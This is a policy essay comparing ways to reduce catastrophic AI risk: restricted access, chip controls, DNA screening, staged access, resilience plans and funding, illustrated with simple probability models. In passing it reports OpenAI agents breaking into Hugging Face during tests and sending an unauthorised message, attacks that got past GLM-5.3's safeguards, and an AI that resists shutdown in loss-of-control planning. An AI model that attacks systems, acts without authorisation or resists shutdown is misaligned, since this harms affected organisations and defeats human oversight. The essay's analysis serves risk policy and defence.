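Limiting access gives people time to discover the danger. Suppose researchers who study a restricted model have a 10 percent chance each month of finding the hidden ability. Their chance of finding it is 27 percent within three months and 52 percent within seven. But restricting a model can also reduce the number of people looking. Developers have missed dangerous behaviour in their own systems, as the incidents of 2026 showed, and AISI points out that some safety research requires the weights. If the restriction cuts the monthly chance from 10 to 3 percent, the chance of finding the ability within seven months is 19 percent, which is lower than the 27 percent chance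 more researchers would have in three months. A developer that delays release should therefore give outside researchers early access.

Limiting access also reduces the number of actors who could trigger the harm, and this works whether or not anyone has recognised it. If each of *n* actors independently has a chance *q* of causing the harm in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

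**P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ**

With *q* at 0.1 percent, the number of actors makes an enormous difference.

| Actors with access | Chance of harm in a year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

Combined with the earlier example, this gives a rough value for a four-month delay. With 1,000 actors, the chance of harm is 39 percent after six months of exposure and 15 percent after two. If nobody ever discovers the danger, the delay only postpones the exposure and hardly matters after a few years.

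Publishing a model's weights doesn't immediately let everyone use it. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla suggests running it on at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points lower than the leader. But people can rent computing power, and AISI estimates that one long run of GLM-5.2 on its simulated network cost about $46. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year. The number of capable actors therefore probably rises in stages, starting with organisations that have money and expertise.

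Real actors are neither independent nor equally dangerous. If their risks rise and fall together, for instance because one terrorist movement inspires most of the attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is below 63 percent. If most users are harmless and a few are murderous, the number of people with access matters less than whether those few are among them. Identity checks could then reduce the risk by more than the table indicates.

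Nonproliferation does nothing about a danger inside a leading developer, because the developer already has the model. Suppose ten developers each have a 2 percent yearly chance of losing control of their most advanced AI, while 990 outsiders with weaker models each have a 0.001 percent chance of causing similar harm. The total risk is 19.1 percent a year, and shutting out all the outsiders lowers it only to 18.3 percent. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, started in OpenAI's own tests, so no limit on outsiders would have prevented it.

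Reducing the number of leading developers would help more here. With three instead of ten, the chance that at least one loses control falls to about 6 percent, if they are no more careless than before. Chip controls aimed at the frontier make sense for this purpose, but the worry about concentrated power is also most serious here, because three organisations would be left in charge of the most powerful AI. Toner's distinction is therefore useful for more than misuse. Delaying particular capabilities makes sense for someone who mainly fears terrorists, but someone who mainly fears takeover should care about how many organisations train the most advanced systems and how carefully they do it.

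### Screening DNA and guarding weights

Hendrycks, Toner, and Kapoor and Narayanan disagree about a lot, but they all favour screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening controls a physical step in making a virus, so it works the same way whether the customer used a closed model, a downloaded one or no AI at all. It also doesn't get weaker as AI gets cheaper, and it doesn't restrict AI research.

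Screening can miss things too. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe it as a way to refuse orders for known pathogens, and a new design may not resemble any of them. A buyer can also look for a company that doesn't screen, so a rule has to cover nearly every supplier. Screening is still probably the best first measure for a government worried about a secret biological attack, because it doesn't depend on warning about the particular group or model.

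If a thief copies a restricted model's weights, the thief and anyone they share them with get the model's abilities immediately, with no buffer. Good security can prevent this, but it preserves the buffer only until somebody else publishes an equally capable model, which took about four months for the hacking skills of Mythos Preview. Security is more useful for abilities where open models are further behind.

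Once a developer publishes a model's weights, securing them no longer limits access, and anyone who downloads them can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own protected models. The comparison favors Anthropic's own product, but AISI also found that safeguards were little obstacle when it tested other open models.

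This makes the proposed ban on releasing expert-level virology models important, but it would be hard to achieve because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that China would have its own reasons to agree, since terrorists threaten it too, and note that the United States has worked with both Russia and China to control weapons of mass destruction out of self-interest. The AI Futures Project also has treaties in mind when it defends nonproliferation. So far, the Chinese government has let its companies publish very capable models.

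### Staged access

Under staged access, a developer gives a powerful model to trusted defenders before anyone else. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI restricts access to its models' strongest hacking abilities through a similar programme called Daybreak. Fasano and colleagues say the Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had comparable models.

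After a flaw is found, it still has to be fixed. By November the project's public ledger still listed very few fixes, so the partners had spent most of the buffer adding to the queue of repairs. Even a finished fix can help attackers for a while. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes its security fixes before it ships them to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, given published fixes, worked out the underlying flaws and built attacks on six recent Firefox releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A victim only had to load a web page. In the formula above, the defences are therefore not ready until users have installed the update. Shortening the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it may be one of the easiest ways to get more out of a buffer.

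Staged access can also shut out defenders who aren't on the list. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, a technology executive points out that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it couldn't get access to capable enough closed ones. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini of the security firm Hacktron describe a related problem in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*. They can work around a model that openly refuses security work, but they find hidden restrictions worse because they can't tell why the model is performing badly. They also worry that export controls will cut off their access, with some reason, since the US government restricted the latest versions of Mythos before lifting the order.

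How much security a restricted programme adds depends on how much better its model is than open models. In tests by the company Vals on simulated corporate networks, OpenAI's restricted model completed 81 percent of the tasks and an open model from DeepSeek completed 73 percent, according to a Russian report, The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. If that result holds up more widely, excluding an ordinary hospital's security team from the programme would leave the hospital less protected while denying attackers little. Developers could reduce this problem by admitting defenders faster and by planning from the start for an open model to catch up.

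### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can first try to make the model less dangerous. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

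The removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement from one model to the next. That is a small gain in safety, perhaps only weeks of delay at the current pace of progress. Removal has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because an attacker who downloads the weights has to teach the model what it lacks instead of just switching off a refusal. The method might work better in biology, where much of the practical know-how is hard to find in text, but the result for hacking is no evidence of that. Finding flaws in software overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, which Moonshot's customers want the model to be good at.

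### The November chip rule

Until recently, Chinese companies could avoid much of the effect of US chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. Dylan Patel, founder of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, said this made part of the restrictions pointless, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

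Tighter controls on renting may already be slowing open-weight models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases, and the lag, now three to six months, could grow to about nine. That forecast also assumes that American companies get better at stopping *distillation*, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. The defences in the example take nine months, so a nine-month lag would remove the exposure. But the forecast is only a few weeks old and relies partly on unnamed sources.

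Chinese companies also have ways to adapt. DeepSeek is moving to chips made by Huawei, and Moonshot, which has roughly 300 employees, developed its own training software because it was short of chips. Kapoor and Narayanan expect limits on access to erode in this way, because the core techniques for building AI are widely known and AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium.

The controls may even encourage open releases. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI and former government adviser, thinks Chinese companies publish their weights partly because they lack the chips to run the models for customers. If he is right, a chip shortage delays strong Chinese models but makes their developers more likely to publish the weights. The rule also can't restrict GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, which people have already downloaded.

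## What would a combined strategy look like?

Governments can act before the argument about AI's future is settled, because many measures help no matter who turns out to be right. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups and hope that people with very different views of AI can agree on three of them.

| Group | Examples | If AI is a normal technology | If someone builds a superintelligence |
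|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting society in general | A free press, fair labour markets | Helps | Helps |
| Building capacity | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government | Helps | Helps |
| Specific defences | Early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protections | Helps | Helps |
| Spreading AI, and control over it, more widely | Open model releases, AI tools for defenders, several regulators instead of one | Helps | May make it harder to control |

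Most of the conflict is in the last group, though some policies in that group are easier to reverse than others. A government can merge two regulators, and a company can withdraw access to a model it hosts, but neither can recall a model that people have downloaded. Much of the disagreement is therefore about open-weight releases of very capable models and the restrictions that would prevent them.

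Those restrictions can in turn weaken resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor say nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also leave more people dependent on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all. In the 2000s, for example, worms spread widely partly because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise would work, though Toner's idea of delaying only particular dangerous capabilities looks like a partial compromise.

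Agreement on the other three groups doesn't solve the problem of risks that give no warning. Early warning systems, incident reports and whistleblowers help by giving someone a signal to act on. They can reduce the number of these risks by revealing dangers that would otherwise stay hidden, but they don't help with the dangers they miss.

### Rules that wait for evidence

Many proposals try to avoid acting too early by tying a restriction to a trigger. AI companies have adopted *if-then commitments* of this kind, in which a company commits to adding certain safeguards or holding a model back if the model is found to have a certain dangerous ability. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, recommends starting with rough commitments and revising them often, as AI companies do with their products. Rules written too early could be badly designed,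 but a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades to develop.

Learning from experience works well for gradual harms. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles grew. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and campaigns against drink-driving helped. Every crash gave people evidence about what to fix, and no single crash could kill everyone on the road.

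The same approach fails for risks that give no warning, as an example shows. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that some danger will cause 100 units of harm within ten years, and a rule against it does half a unit of harm each year it is in force. If the danger is real, a standing rule, in force from the start, prevents 80 units of harm. A triggered rule begins only when evidence appears. If the danger is real and gradual, evidence appears after five years, and the triggered rule still prevents 70 units. If the danger gives no warning, the catastrophe is the first evidence, so the triggered rule prevents nothing.

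| | Average cost | Average harm prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing rule, either danger | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Triggered rule, gradual danger | 0.25 | 7 | 6.75 |
| Triggered rule, unwarned danger | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

Waiting is better for the gradual danger because nine times out of ten the government never has to pay for the rule. Only a standing rule helps against the danger that gives no warning, but it still has to cost less than it saves. If the chance of harm were 1 percent instead of 10, the rule would cost 5 units and save 0.8, so it would be worth having only if it cost less than 0.08 units a year.

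The choice of trigger also matters. If-then commitments usually depend on tests of what a model can do, so they can take effect before anyone gets hurt. They cover some of the extreme risks that would otherwise come without warning, although such tests have missed dangerous behaviour. Triggers that depend on harm are much weaker. In October 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would have restricted the government's power to block a model unless it posed imminent catastrophic harm, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If a danger gives no signal, nobody could show in time that the harm was imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

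Some triggers loosen the rules. For example, Mengesha points out that Anthropic has said a developer's required safeguards can be lowered if a competitor passes a capability threshold without having those safeguards in place.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in mid-2026 that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on policies such as transparency laws, which keep options open and prepare for a fast reaction later. He judged these policies "not enough", though they had felt like all that was possible.

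### A minimum that doesn't wait

A combined strategy could have a small set of preventive measures that apply whether or not anything has gone wrong. Permanent resilience measures would limit the damage from whatever prevention missed. For gradual risks, governments would set rules and tighten or loosen them as evidence came in.

The standing minimum should cover only irreversible harms, and its cost should be acceptable even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. It should also work without anyone knowing which group or model to worry about. Screening DNA orders and protecting the weights of the most capable models both fit this description well. Another good candidate is isolating hacking tests from the internet, which Anthropic believes would have prevented its own incidents in 2026. A general licence for AI developers is a poor fit because it would be expensive and would cover much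 harmless work.

Critics of restrictions expect any such minimum to grow, with good reason. Officials can always find a case for keeping or extending the rules, because they can treat a quiet year as proof that the rules work and an incident as proof that they are too weak. Controls on access also have to get harsher as AI gets cheaper, though established companies may not mind. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a complaint about Anthropic's proposals from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He argues that when rules apply only to developers with large legal teams, those developers end up writing the rules and shutting out everyone else. He also calls the regulator a single point of failure, because the proposals include no plan for controlling the officials.

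Expiry dates are a partial answer, since they force legislators to vote again if they want to keep a rule. The US Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 and then kept renewing them for almost two decades, but it let a 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapse after ten years. An expiry date therefore doesn't guarantee that a rule will end, and it can let a useful rule lapse.

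For catastrophes that come without warning, the bigger worry is that a rule will lapse because nothing has happened. Suppose legislators think there is a 50 percent chance that a danger exists and that, if it does, it has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. After five years without a catastrophe, the chance that the danger exists has fallen only to 49.4 percent. A review that counts years without a catastrophe is therefore almost worthless. Reviewers could learn much more by placing fake orders for dangerous DNA to see whether they get through, or by repeating the laboratory trials that measure how much AI helps novices. They should also find out what the rules have cost and whether small companies have left the market.

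Stated limits deal with growth more directly. A law could specify the abilities it covers, the companies it binds and the maximum cost to them, and require a new vote for anything beyond that. It could also set conditions for dropping a restriction, for example once an open-weight model with the same ability has been available for a year, because by then the restriction would protect almost nobody. A frightened legislature could still override these limits after an attack, but it would have to do so openly.

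### Four proposals and who would pay

Mengesha proposes a *Scenario Response Registry*, in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would record in advance how they would respond to particular emergencies. An independent panel would choose the scenarios. Each organisation would file the threshold at which it would act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The public authority in charge would look for gaps and suggest improvements. Organisations with good plans could receive lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing power. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act once events crossed their own threshold.

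The registry is mainly for gradual risks and the aftermath of a first failure. It could shorten reaction times, which might have helped at OpenAI in 2026, where some staff saw warning signs for weeks before the company acted. It wouldn't prevent an event that nobody sees coming. Taxpayers would presumably fund the authority, while the organisations would pay for their own planning, bonds and emergency capacity. The bonds could backfire, because a company that loses money for ignoring its threshold has a reason to set the threshold very high. Mengesha also expects that some organisations may file plans they can't or won't carry out, so the proposal's regular exercises may be more useful than the written plans.

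*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers only loss of control, and separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. The first kind needs response plans. For accidents, such as AI agents interacting too quickly for people to intervene, the plan is to use automatic circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges. If an AI system actively resists, officials would authorise increasingly drastic steps, from isolating one system to shutting down networks or even power supplies. No response would work in the second kind, so any useful measures must be taken beforehand. For example, engineers could ensure that people can always shut down large power plants by hand, and that robots stop working without regular authorisation from a system that people control.

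This advance work does apply to catastrophes that come without warning, because it aims to make an irreversible loss recoverable and doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. Gruetzemacher also wants secure supplies of food, medicine and power, so that leaders will be willing to shut down a network if they need to. The drastic steps are much less useful without warning, because they require great confidence that the threat is real, and the framework leaves out detection. Gruetzemacher also gives no costs and admits that it is unclear who could manage such an ambitious programme. Power companies, data centres and robot makers would probably pay for the engineering, and taxpayers for most of the emergency supplies.

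*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, sets aside extreme scenarios and plans for frequent AI accidents that fall short of catastrophe. Its advice ranges from steps for individuals to steps for national governments. Someone who lets an AI agent manage their money should keep a separate account that the agent can't use. A company can cap how many orders an agent places per hour. Infrastructure operators should be able to go back to running things manually, and data centres should be able to stop one customer's system without cutting off the others.

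Most of these measures address gradual risk, although caps and manual fallbacks also limit the damage from some surprises. Households, companies and operators would mostly pay for their own precautions. The government would pay for public education and technical help, and perhaps for losses too large for private insurers. Jackson argues that resilience can be a competitive advantage, because a country that loses less to accidents may eventually gain more from AI than a rival that developed it first. This gives governments a self-interested reason to fund resilience, but only against accidents they expect to survive.

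Amodei's plan of 30 November 2026 concerns the leading developers themselves. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists what he wants from legislation:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally
- mandatory outside testing, with government power to block dangerous models
- independent evaluators inside companies, with roughly the access of an employee
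- a speed limit on AI that improves AI
- a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry

The last of these would let the government block training or use if capabilities pass certain limits and safeguards have not improved to match, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

The speed limit could be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is allowed to help build the next one. Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. It would apply to every such model even without any sign of trouble, so it could be part of the standing minimum. It also covers loss of control and secret capability jumps inside a developer, which limits on outsiders can't address.

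A fixed wait slows progress most when progress is fastest. If each generation of models takes 180 days to build, a 60-day wait makes that 240 days, a third longer. If AI had cut the time to 30 days, the same wait would make it 90 days, three times as long. The real slowdown would be smaller because older models could keep working during the wait.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, though it may lengthen this, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. For comparison, OpenAI took 68 days in 2026 to act on its agents' first unauthorised message. A wait of this kind, however long, restricts only the use of a model to improve later models, so it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test.

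Critics say the plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says nothing in it would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically, Common Dreams reports. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project argue that case-by-case review is doomed to fail because nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers, so companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly suspects that a reluctant company could game risk reports without much difficulty. These objections are strong against relying on assessments and tests, but weaker against the wait, which only requires someone to judge whether a model is much more capable, not whether it is safe.

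Most of the burden would fall on developers and their investors, through delayed products and a smaller lead over competitors. Anthropic has already postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this delay "very substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A law would keep a company that waits from falling as far behind, because its American competitors would have to wait too. For the same reason, Amodei wants stronger export controls to keep China from catching up.

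### Where the money goes now

The available evidence suggests that most money labelled as AI safety goes to prevention, although figures that separate prevention from resilience are hard to find. *Building global resilience to AI risks*, from the charity Founders Pledge, makes this claim about funding in general. Founders Pledge's own resilience grant gave $156,770 to a Washington think tank to study how the US government could detect and respond to AI threats.

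The larger philanthropic sums are in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 total. It also reports that Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to give $20 million to $40 million. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 86 percent of the fund's 2025 grants went to AI and 7 percent to biology, but some of the AI money may go to resilience and some of the biology money to prevention.

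InfoCom reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others will follow. The training delay also helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Nearly all of this work is prevention, as one would expect, because a developer controls its own models but not the country's hospitals.

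Public spending is the hardest to compare. In 2023, the British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, whose best-known work is testing models. But much of the public money that would help in an AI catastrophe is in budgets for health, civil defence and power grids, which are not labelled as AI safety. Comparing only the labelled money therefore makes resilience look more neglected than it is.

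The Next Web reported in September that the head of the foundation Coefficient Giving expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since done so. Even 1 percent of the $40 billion would be $400 million a year. However, this money would depend on the value of AI companies, so it might shrink after a serious AI accident, when society needed it.

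### Why resilience is undersupplied

Mengesha's explanation is that resilience benefits everyone, but only a few have to slow down, limit a product or pay for capacity they may never use. Companies also like to keep their options open, so they resist writing down exactly when they would act. Even where somebody sets up a monitoring system, it declines into occasional check-ins without steady funding.

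Jackson describes another obstacle, which researchers noticed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A company may not protect itself if it expects to suffer from its neighbours' failures anyway. Suppose ten companies share a network, and each unprotected company has a 10 percent yearly chance of starting an incident that costs every company 100 units. Protection removes that chance and costs 5 units. If the other nine are unprotected, a company that protects itself lowers the chance of an incident only from 65 to 61 percent, which saves it about 3.9 units, less than the 5 it spends. If the other nine are protected, it lowers the chance from 10 percent to zero and saves 10 units. So all ten may stay unprotected unless a government or an industry agreement gets them to act together.

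Restrictions are easier to organise. One agency can enforce an export control against a few companies, which bear most of the cost, and politicians can announce it the same day. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects majorities in both American parties for stronger export controls and for enforcement against chip smuggling. Wiblin also sees signs of broad support for whistleblower protections and incident reporting, which don't restrict access but also cost the treasury little. Governments may favour restrictions as much for their low public cost as for what they restrict.

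Gruetzemacher and Founders Pledge both argue that resilience is more achievable than prevention because it doesn't require anyone to win or slow a race. They are probably right that resilience has fewer opponents, but it still needs funding, and often no single organisation is responsible for requesting it.

### Biological risk from screening to vaccines

Biological defence is a good place to combine these approaches because most of the measures also protect people from natural diseases and from attackers who don't use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, saying that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. They want governments to fix their long underinvestment in pandemic prevention without prioritising measures aimed only at AI. That is sound advice for most of the budget, though a developer's safeguards may still stop an attacker who would otherwise succeed.

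The first defence is screening DNA orders. DNA companies would pay for this and would probably pass the cost on to their customers. Gruetzemacher also suggests monitoring bioengineering equipment, which would help with laboratories that can make their own DNA instead of ordering it.

If an attack gets past screening, the outcome depends on how fast the virus spreads and how fast people react. Suppose the outbreak starts with 100 infected people and the total doubles every 5 days. Doctors notice it on day 30, and a vaccine is ready 100 days later. Masks, ventilation and other protection can lengthen the doubling time to 10 days.

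| Defences before the vaccine | Infections when noticed | Infections when the vaccine is ready |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,400 | 6.7 billion |
| Protection from day 30 | 6,400 | 6.6 million |
| Better monitoring finds the virus on day 15, and protection starts then | 800 | 820,000 |
| Protection already in place on day 1 | 800 | 820,000 |

The figure of 6.7 billion is too high, because a real outbreak slows as it runs out of people to infect, but the differences are still large. In this example, having protection in place from the start helps as much as noticing the virus 15 days earlier. The two can fail for different reasons, though. Sewage testing may miss a virus that nobody thought to look for, whereas ventilation works against any airborne virus.

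The vaccine is the slowest part. After COVID-19, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine development, set a target of 100 days. In 2020, scientists published the virus's genetic sequence 326 days before Britain authorised the first vaccine to complete a large trial, and making enough doses took longer still. In the example, a 326-day wait would let the virus reach nearly everyone, even at the slower doubling time. Faster vaccines and better protection therefore depend on each other, because protection has to hold back the outbreak until the vaccine arrives. Jackson likewise expects a country to need resilience to get through the early phase of an AI-enabled pandemic, before other responses are available.

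Taxpayers would have to fund most of the monitoring, vaccine research and spare factory capacity, while employers and building owners would pay for much of the ventilation. A government that can't afford everything and worries mainly about a secret attack should probably start with screening and then improve the air in its most crowded public buildings, because neither measure depends on anyone noticing the outbreak first.
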